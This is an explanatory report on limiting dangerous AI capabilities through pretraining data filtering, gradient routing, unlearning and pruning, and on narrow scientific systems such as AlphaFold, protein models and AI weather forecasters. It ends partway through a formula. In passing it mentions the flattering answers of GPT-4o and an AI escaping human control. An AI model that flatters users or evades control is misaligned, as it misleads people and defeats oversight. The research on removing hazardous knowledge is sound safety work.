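O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some without text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. They removed every pretraining document that contained two or more terms from a specialist list, 8.42% of the total. For the final phase of training, which uses a smaller and better set of documents, they tried the same rule, which removed 9.36%, and a gentler one, which had a small language model check each flagged document and removed 4.96%. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, reports in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that screening over 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to the computation.

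The team tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, they also scored each answer separately so the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no apparent loss outside biology. However, the unfiltered model was quite weak. The team had trained it only until it reached about 50% on the original questions.

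Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a medium-sized model, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores in general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. This is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*, because the model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with and lost only part of it.

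Hazardous text is hard to tell from useful text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Their most accurate classifier on test documents was a large model given written instructions, but when they added it as a second check, the filter failed to lower scores on the hazardous questions, which rose slightly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

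Hazardous passages can also sit inside harmless documents, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology score fell slightly, while its scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects held up. It predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about a 30th of the computation.

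Removing hazardous knowledge might make a model harder to control, since a model may need to recognise a dangerous question in order to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

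Filtering had more effect in larger models, even though a more capable model might be able to work out more of what it had never read. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found it in biological models trained without viral proteins. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any subject mostly by getting better at language generally, which it can learn from other text. On their account, a larger model has already learned the general patterns, so more of its further improvement has to come from text about the subject.

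This is encouraging for selective advancement, but the language models in the 2026 experiments were smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are themselves far smaller than leading models. Most of the 2026 experiments also measure only how well a model predicts text. A model that can reason for hours might fill gaps that these models could not. Removed knowledge can also sometimes be restored by further training or supplied to the model as text.

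AI companies also filter training data, but they publish little about the results. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, which anyone can download, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies avoid describing their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns.

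### Confining a subject to part of the network

A model pretrained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user. A company that wanted to offer a model with virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold that knowledge from everyone else would have to pretrain two models. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a way to get both models from a single training run.

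Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments that training would otherwise make to a network's parameters, depending on the topic of the training text. Shilov and colleagues developed an improved version and used it to separate knowledge of biology from the rest of what a 254-million-parameter model learned from Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (which carry information between words) for biology.

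On articles labelled as biology, the model uses the whole network to make its predictions, but training adjusts only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, the team switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the team sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what the model learned about biology.

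Labelling mistakes harm this method less than they harm filtering. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, training on unlabelled text about the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

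The Wikipedia experiment compared the paper's method with two data filters, one that removed only biology and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model trained with the paper's method had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, and more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. It also lost a small amount of general knowledge, about as much as would be lost by training with 5% less computation.

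Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects with a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to every layer for each subject. For example, text about virology passes through both the shared network and the virology module. Training on this text always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the shared network only half of the time. When training on general text, the team occasionally switched on a random module so that the shared network would work with or without one. A model with four modules, each of which can be kept or deleted, gives 2⁴ = 16 models.

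The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did and left general performance nearly unchanged. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the text had no labels. Roland and colleagues report that an ordinary model would need 60% of its training to predict text on a removed subject as well as the GRAM model did, and 85% to match the filtered model.

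Predicting the text of a virology paper takes a great deal of grammar, scientific style and general knowledge, which the method was not meant to remove. Even the 60% result, which seems poor for a removal method, is therefore weak evidence of how much virology knowledge the model retains. The team did not test the model on real tasks.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviour rather than knowledge, using reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When the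 training process detects an unwanted behaviour, it adjusts only a removable add-on.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning takes less computation to test than leaving hazardous data out of training, because it starts from an existing model. Li and colleagues published WMDP in 2024 with an unlearning method called RMU, which trains the model further so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. Researchers came to use WMDP as a standard test and RMU as the baseline for their own methods.

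Later work, up to 2026, suggests that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises findings that much of the supposedly unlearned information stays in the model's parameters, and that some methods make the model produce nonsense instead of cleanly removing a capability. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the effect of RMU was about seven times easier to reverse than that of gradient routing. Rathi and Radford found that RMU became less durable relative to filtering as models grew.

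*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) observes that a model can often infer a removed fact from related facts. For example, a model from which a composer's birth year has been removed may still retain the year she died and her age at death. The paper proposes finding these supporting facts and removing enough of them to prevent the inference. This makes forgetting more thorough, but removing each hazardous fact then means removing some harmless ones too.

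One way to make unlearning last is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this by removing arithmetic and a language, with models trained on filtered data as the benchmark. According to Rathi and Radford, the resulting models matched those trained only on harmless data. But the approach requires training a second model from scratch, which uses up much of the compute that unlearning saves over filtering. The models tested had at most 500 million parameters.

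Pruning can also leave part of a skill behind, as Michaud and colleagues often found in small networks that had learned two separate parity puzzles. They tried to delete one puzzle and keep the other. They ranked neurons by how much removing each one affected the puzzle they wanted to keep, then pruned the least important first.

The unwanted skill was hard to remove because the skills were usually spread over many neurons, some of which were used for both puzzles. The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. With some seeds, the network lost the unwanted skill permanently. The two puzzles used different bits and neither helped with the other, so the overlap came from how the networks happened to store the skills. The fact that a skill is hard to remove is therefore poor evidence that other skills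 depend on it.

Overlap of this kind can be reduced. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the puzzle they wanted to keep, while minimising

prediction error + λ × (sum of the lengths of all neurons' weight vectors)

The length of a neuron's weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty pushes a neuron's weights toward zero with the same strength however small they get, so neurons that contribute little end up with weights of zero. A penalty on squared lengths would weaken as the weights shrank. After this training, the team could prune the networks further without harming the wanted skill, and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

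They had less success with a real language model, the small open model Llama-3.2-1B, which they pruned to keep its ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, the pruned models did better than new models of the same size trained on the same amount of Python. However, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the team had not found a set of Python neurons. They also did not check which other skills the pruned models had lost.

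### Facts and shared skills

Most of the successes so far involve facts rather than skills. A fact about a virus appears in a limited number of documents, and a model trained without them may be unable to work it out. But a model learns skills like debugging and planning from material throughout its training data, and these skills have both good and bad uses. If this distinction holds, developers should be able to withhold facts with little effect on other abilities, while removing a shared skill should damage everything that relies on it.

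O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge. Earlier researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data.

The evidence that facts can be removed is fairly good. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that has a small set of neurons for each source document, alongside a shared network for general abilities. Switching off the set for one article largely removed the facts that appeared only in that article. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that deleting a tiny share of a model's parameters could stop it reciting memorised passages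 while its other predictions stayed intact. Facts that appear in many places, or that follow from other facts, are harder to isolate.

Some results also suggest that removing or suppressing specific content can damage other abilities. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied standard unlearning methods to models that write out their reasoning. The methods often left sensitive information in the reasoning even when they removed it from the answer, and they damaged the models' ability to reason. One method reduced accuracy to zero on every mathematics test. *UNBIND* (2026), which tries to stop models from reproducing particular pieces of code, warns that stronger suppression can also weaken predictions needed for other programs.

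But developers can remove some skills. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reduced a model's score on a programming test to zero while preserving its ability to solve school mathematics problems, although earlier work had found that programming and mathematics use overlapping neurons. The zero may overstate the loss, since a model can fail every programming problem by writing its answers in an unusable form. Still, experiments have also removed Spanish, arithmetic and Lisp. All of these skills have their own training material, and a model can do most other things without them.

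It may therefore be more useful to distinguish abilities that have their own data from abilities that many tasks share. Facts usually belong to the first group, as do some skills. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) tried more directly to tell factual knowledge from reasoning inside a network in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*. They altered the weights of five finished models in a uniform way, without retraining, and found that scores for facts, language and deduction shifted unevenly. This is at most weak evidence that the abilities are separate. The pattern varied a great deal between models, so it does not show that they occupy different parts of the network.

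Cybersecurity is the hardest case for selective advancement because it relies heavily on skills shared with ordinary programming. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports an unlearning method that greatly lowered scores on WMDP's questions about attacking computers, with little effect on questions about ordinary computing. But a model can fail those questions about attacks and still be good at finding mistakes in software. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while most of the programming data went to the shared network, so deleting the module probably removed knowledge of published attacks but left most of the programming skill.

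*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computers, and whether dangerous skills can emerge from data that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. Claude Opus 5 gained cyber skills without targeted training, which suggests that dangerous skills can emerge this way. Anthropic has tried to reduce attack skills in another model, Claude Opus 4.7.

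Hazardous biology also overlaps considerably with harmless biology, although it should be easier to separate because more of it is specialised knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. It proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training data instead of removing them, so that the model can learn what to refuse. In its experiments, models that retained more of the hazardous subject refused more precisely. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refused well without having learned the subject at all, but they were refusing a whole field, which is easier than refusing only the dangerous questions within one. A model that keeps the marked knowledge still has the hazardous capability, so its safety depends on withholding that capability successfully.

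## AlphaFold and other biological models

DeepMind taught AlphaFold one skill using only data about proteins, whereas filtering and unlearning remove one subject from a broad model or its data. AlphaFold is the strongest example of a major scientific capability achieved without general ability. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Whether developers can repeat this success in other sciences depends on how AlphaFold works and what it started with.

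### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Physical forces determine the shape, but simulating them takes too much computation, even for medium-sized proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues presented, relies heavily on evolutionary data instead.

Before AlphaFold's network runs, programs search databases for related proteins and line them up in a table, with one protein per row and one position in the chain per column. As Rothman explains, residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch. A mutation that makes residue 12 bulkier may ruin the protein unless residue 80 becomes smaller. The two positions therefore vary together in the relatives that survived, which suggests that they touch. AlphaFold can also use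 a few known structures of similar proteins, if there are any.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on this table and a second one with an entry for every pair of residues. In each of 48 successive blocks, it uses the sequences to update its estimates of how each pair is positioned, and uses the pairs to update its representation of the sequences. The estimates have to fit a shape that can exist in space. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. DeepMind therefore designed the network to update each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair belongs to.

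The last part, the structure module, produces coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. It treats each residue as a rigid piece that can move and turn independently, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves them into place. The whole network then refines the result in further passes. The network also gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, so biologists can judge which parts of a structure to trust. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy.

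### Training data, cost and accuracy

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. At the time, around 100,000 different proteins had known structures. To get more training data, the team used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. It kept the confident predictions and trained the final network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from the archive.

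Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each chip has two cores and can perform at most about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so one training run used at most

64 chips × 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 950,400 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ operations

The true figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, at least 40 times as many as one AlphaFold run. DeepMind trained five final networks as well as the early version, but even six full runs would total at most a seventh of GPT-3's operations. AlphaFold's training compute was closer to that of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that took about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations to train, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

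AlphaFold 2 is also much smaller than GPT-3, with about 95 million parameters compared with 175 billion, though this exaggerates the difference in how much computation they need. *SimpleFold* (2025) reports that AlphaFold 2 uses over 20 times as much computation per prediction as a newer protein model that has 30 times as many parameters.

None of these figures include the cost of producing the data. Determining a single protein structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold was cheap to train partly because other scientists had already done that work.

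DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a protein structure prediction contest held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are unpublished, and entrants usually have three weeks to submit predictions. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Both figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

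### Later systems

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from proteins to the molecules they interact with, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* notes that the new design works directly on atoms and no longer depends on the geometry of amino acids, so it can handle other molecules.

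Carlos Outeiral, an Oxford biochemist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that the series has slowed because its main source of information is running out. According to DeepTech深科技's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026), he thinks AlphaFold mostly learned the evolutionary relationships between proteins and not the physics that holds molecules together. A 2025 experiment supports him. Researchers altered the binding pocket of a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They first removed the parts that hold ATP in place, then nearly filled the pocket with bulky residues. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still tended to place the ATP in its usual position.

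If Outeiral is right, AlphaFold required even less general understanding than its accuracy suggests, and the same approach may not work for problems that lack an evolutionary record.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, announced a system called IsoDDE in February 2026. It more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules. The company has not released the full design or the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from better methods or from private experiments.

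Other developers have built broader models of proteins. A protein language model learns from sequences much as a chatbot's base model learns from text, and researchers can then adapt it to many tasks. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained one called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences and released it with ESMFold2, which predicts structures. Biohub's models can also design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as specialised models like AlphaFold. That is still modest by chatbot standards. One of the largest protein models, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about twice as much as GPT-3 but came three years later.

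The start-up SimpleX has combined protein prediction with a language model that reasons in words. Its model, Tetra-1, alternates between text and protein structures in a single chain of reasoning, according to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026). SimpleX reports that Tetra-1 beats AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE and Claude Opus 5.5 on structures unlike any known ones. If the result holds, it suggests that general reasoning helps where evolutionary data is scarce. A company that wants the best predictor would then have a reason to give it language skills, which AlphaFold never needed.

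### What made AlphaFold possible

AlphaFold depended on decades of public data in standard formats. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reported about 213,000 entries in the Protein Data Bank and estimated that public databases held some 7 billion protein sequences. Most of the sequences came from reading DNA, which is far cheaper than determining structures. Jumper and colleagues tested how much the sequences mattered by removing two large collections, which include many proteins from microbes in soil and seawater. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than a point on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. AlphaFold also does much worse on proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

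The goal was also unusually clear because a structure is a list of coordinates. A program can measure how far each atom is from its true position, and training can reduce that error directly. CASP then tested methods on proteins their makers had never seen. CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could show clearly, even to itself, whether it had succeeded.

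Drug design meets these conditions less well. A synthetic drug molecule has no evolutionary relatives to compare it with, and chemists put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰. Small changes to a molecule can also make it bind tens or hundreds of times more strongly or weakly, and more computing power can't make up for missing measurements.

But people can create some of the missing conditions. OpenBind, a project led by Britain's Diamond Light Source, uses automated chemistry and X-ray imaging to build a public dataset of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Its first release, in May 2026, covered 699 compounds and included measurements of binding strength for 601. The work is slow and expensive, and the dataset is tiny compared with the protein archives. Still, it gives funders a way to speed up one useful capability without training a general model. The approach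 should work best where researchers can state the goal precisely and check the answers, which is harder for tasks such as judging whether a research programme is worthwhile.

### What AlphaFold leaves to people

Researchers have used AlphaFold's predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops, but they chose the goals and did the laboratory work. AlphaFold does not decide which protein is worth studying, form a hypothesis or run an experiment. It usually predicts one likely shape for a protein, although many proteins switch between several as they work, and it doesn't show how a chain folds into its final form. Moult says many such problems remain unsolved.

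Much of scientific research therefore still needs agency, from either people or other software. An agent can use a specialised model as a tool, so a predictor without agency can become part of a system that has it, as with the Scientist AI. In *Google Antigravity*, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent-based workbench that finds, evaluates and ranks possible antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein chains that kill microbes.

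### Shared methods and people

Selective advancement could also fail if research on a narrow system produces methods that speed up general AI. In AlphaFold's case, most of the known borrowing went the other way, from other AI research to protein prediction. Attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input to combine, had succeeded in language models before protein researchers adopted it. DeepMind also hid parts of the aligned protein sequences and trained AlphaFold to fill them in, as Google had done with words to train its language model BERT. DeepMind further trained AlphaFold on the network's own confident predictions, which resembles a method from image recognition.

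The parts that DeepMind invented for proteins have less obvious uses elsewhere. For example, a chatbot doesn't need to keep the distances between residues consistent with the geometry of triangles. Even for proteins, these parts may not be essential, since *SimpleFold* replaces the Evoformer with a plainer transformer and takes much of its information from a protein language model. So AlphaFold probably did little to advance the design of general models, though it needed earlier progress in general methods. A policy that slowed all AI research in the 2010s would probably have delayed AlphaFold too.

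Researchers move from specialised to general AI more easily than technical components such as AlphaFold's triangle updates do. In early 2026 Jumper and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, joined a Google team working to improve its AI's programming skills, and in June both announced moves to Anthropic. 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), relaying *Financial Times* reporting, adds that DeepMind has moved most of AlphaFold's original authors to other teams, some of them building on its general model Gemini. Nobody can say how much these researchers' work on proteins will contribute to general AI. But funding narrow AI as an alternative to general AI also trains people who can later work on either.

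### Hazards of narrow models

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that a malicious expert could misuse a model with powerful biological skills even if the model could do nothing else. On this view, the first large-scale harms from AI may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

The argument is sound for misuse, because the expert supplies the goal and the planning that a narrow biological model lacks. The user must also do all the laboratory work, which limits how many people could misuse such a model. The argument doesn't extend to an AI escaping human control, which Transformer accepts would require a much more general system. Transformer's examples of lost translation work and the flattering answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o are less apt, because they involve skills of general-purpose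 models.

Design models are a greater concern than structure predictors. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a given protein, while a design model proposes new proteins with chosen properties. Researchers want to use this ability to develop medicines, and it is improving quickly. In October 2026, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that solves difficult design problems better than its predecessors. A better understanding of how proteins bind can help someone block a harmful process in the body or cause one. The same narrow model therefore has both useful and hazardous capabilities, and narrowing it in other respects does not separate them.

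Villalobos and Atanasov (2025), in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage*, found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguard, such as filtered training data or restricted access. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. Many of the models without safeguards are probably too weak or too specialised to need them. But most developers of biological sequence models let anyone download them, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

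The computing power used to train a biological model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequences if they used more than 10²³ operations. This was a thousandth of the threshold for other models, yet AlphaFold 2 would still have fallen well below it. Epoch AI also pointed out that a general model could be trained on every known protein sequence without being subject to the lower threshold. The 7 billion known sequences, at about 200 residues each, come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could include all of them without being "primarily" biological.

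### Leaving viruses out of the data

The developers of two leading biological models tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of them by filtering the training data. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins and certain toxins from the training data for the openly released version of its protein model ESM3. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, led the development of Evo 2, which learns from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. Its training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

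Excluding viral proteins removes little training data, since they make up only about 2% of UniProtKB, a major protein database. Evo 2's developers found that the model predicted the excluded viruses' sequences poorly, as intended, but still performed well on other forms of life. The exclusion mainly hinders virologists. A model that can't predict how a mutation affects a human virus is less useful to an attacker, but also to someone designing a vaccine or tracking new variants.

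Outside researchers later recovered part of the missing predictive ability by training Evo 2 further on viral data. This is easier to do with an open model, and the sequences of many viruses are public. The experiments by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues are somewhat encouraging because excluding viral proteins had more effect in their larger models. However, all these tests measure how well a model predicts sequences or the effects of mutations. They don't establish how much an unfiltered model would help someone make a dangerous virus, or how much of that help the filtering removes.

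## Weather forecasting and materials discovery systems

AlphaFold had plenty of public data and a goal that a program could score. Weather forecasting has both advantages, while materials discovery has them only partly. DeepMind has built specialised systems for both tasks, GraphCast to forecast the weather and GNoME to propose new crystals. Both use graph networks, which pass information between linked points. Weather services now run models like GraphCast every day, but chemists still dispute how much GNoME discovered. Since the technology is similar, the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks.

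### How the models make a forecast

GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values: five for the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six for the air, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 levels. As Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) explain in *GraphCast*, the model uses the present state and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in to make the next, producing a ten-day forecast in forty steps.

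In each step, the network moves the values from the grid onto a coarser mesh that covers the globe. The mesh links both neighbouring and distant points, so information can travel far in the 16 rounds of exchange. The network then converts the result into changes to the current weather at each grid point. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of past weather to reduce the squared error of its predictions, without giving it the equations of air movement.

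Training of this kind teaches a model to predict the average of what might happen. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, a prediction of 35°C has the lowest expected squared error, even though 35°C will not occur. Over several days, this blurs GraphCast's forecasts and weakens their peaks.

DeepMind's later model GenCast produces several possible forecasts instead. It uses diffusion, a technique also used in AlphaFold 3 (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). For each 12-hour step, GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible change in the weather, guided by the two most recent weather states. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating the process with different noise produces a set of different forecasts, called an ensemble. If 10 of 50 forecasts contain a heatwave, the estimated chance of a heatwave is 20%.

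### Dependence on physics-based systems

Satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft measure only parts of the atmosphere, and their readings contain errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) estimates the atmosphere's complete state by combining recent observations with an earlier forecast from a physics-based model, which solves equations for how the atmosphere behaves. A reanalysis applies this process to past decades, using one version of the software throughout. GraphCast and GenCast were trained on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, so their training data are partly the output of a physics-based model.

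The AI models also need a complete estimate of the current weather to start from, which usually comes from the same physics-based process. Changes to that process can make their forecasts worse. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that starting conditions from an upgraded physics-based system raised the temperature errors of ECMWF's own AI model by up to 20%. They largely fixed this by training the model further on data from the new system. ECMWF (2026) also describes "rain pox", blobs of false rain far from any real weather system, which it traced partly to a change in the model's starting soil moisture data.

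This dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learned from observations alone, without reanalysis. It takes in the latest 30 hours of observations, in six-hour windows, and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. So far it uses only some of the available observations.

The models depend on physics software and measurements rather than on general AI, which matters for selective advancement. Forecasting, like AlphaFold, needed decades of earlier science, but it did not need a model that could write code or hold a conversation.

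### Accuracy, cost and everyday use

Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while HRES takes about an hour on a supercomputer. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 such combinations, and takes about eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast.

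Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. At peak speed, the chips could perform 2.1 × 10²² operations in that time, less than a tenth of what was needed to train GPT-3. The network has only 36.7 million parameters.

ECMWF now runs its own AI models alongside its physics-based ones. One, introduced in February 2025, produces a single forecast, and another, introduced that July, produces an ensemble of forecasts. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI ensemble was up to 20% more accurate than physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature, ran over ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy. But its grid points were 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres in the physics-based ensemble, which ECMWF still considers essential for fine detail.

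ECMWF's current version, *AIFS ENS v2*, has run since 12 May 2026 and makes 51 forecasts four times a day. With that upgrade, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and three other outside models. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

The US weather agency NOAA deployed its own AI models in December 2025. Its single-forecast model uses up to 99.7% less computing power than the conventional one (CDO Magazine, 2026). According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), the AI ensemble needs 9% of the computing power of the physics-based ensemble and stays accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer. NOAA also combines the two ensembles into a 62-member ensemble, which consistently beat both in early tests. The physics-based forecasts therefore still contain useful information that the AI forecasts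 lack.

### Record-breaking weather

An AI model trained on past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its data, which is when warnings matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested GraphCast and two other AI models on places and times in 2018 and 2020 that broke local records for heat, cold or wind. The 2020 set included about 163,000 heat records. The AI models mostly did better than HRES, a physics-based model, on ordinary weather but worse on records, and they fell further short when records were broken by larger margins. The team concluded that such models struggle to extrapolate. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Erich Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models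 too quickly.

But these were older models that predict an average, and an average understates extremes even when the forecaster knows everything that can be known. Suppose the local record is 39°C, and temperatures of 36°C, 38°C and 40°C are equally likely. The best average forecast is 38°C, which is 2 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 40°C. An ensemble can give the correct one-in-three chance of breaking the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the same three AI models with HRES after applying the same statistical adjustment to every model's forecasts. According to a later summary of this work, the adjusted AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than those from HRES.

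Newer AI ensembles do better on record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of Google's with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. The researchers also used the Brier score, which averages

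(forecast probability − outcome)²

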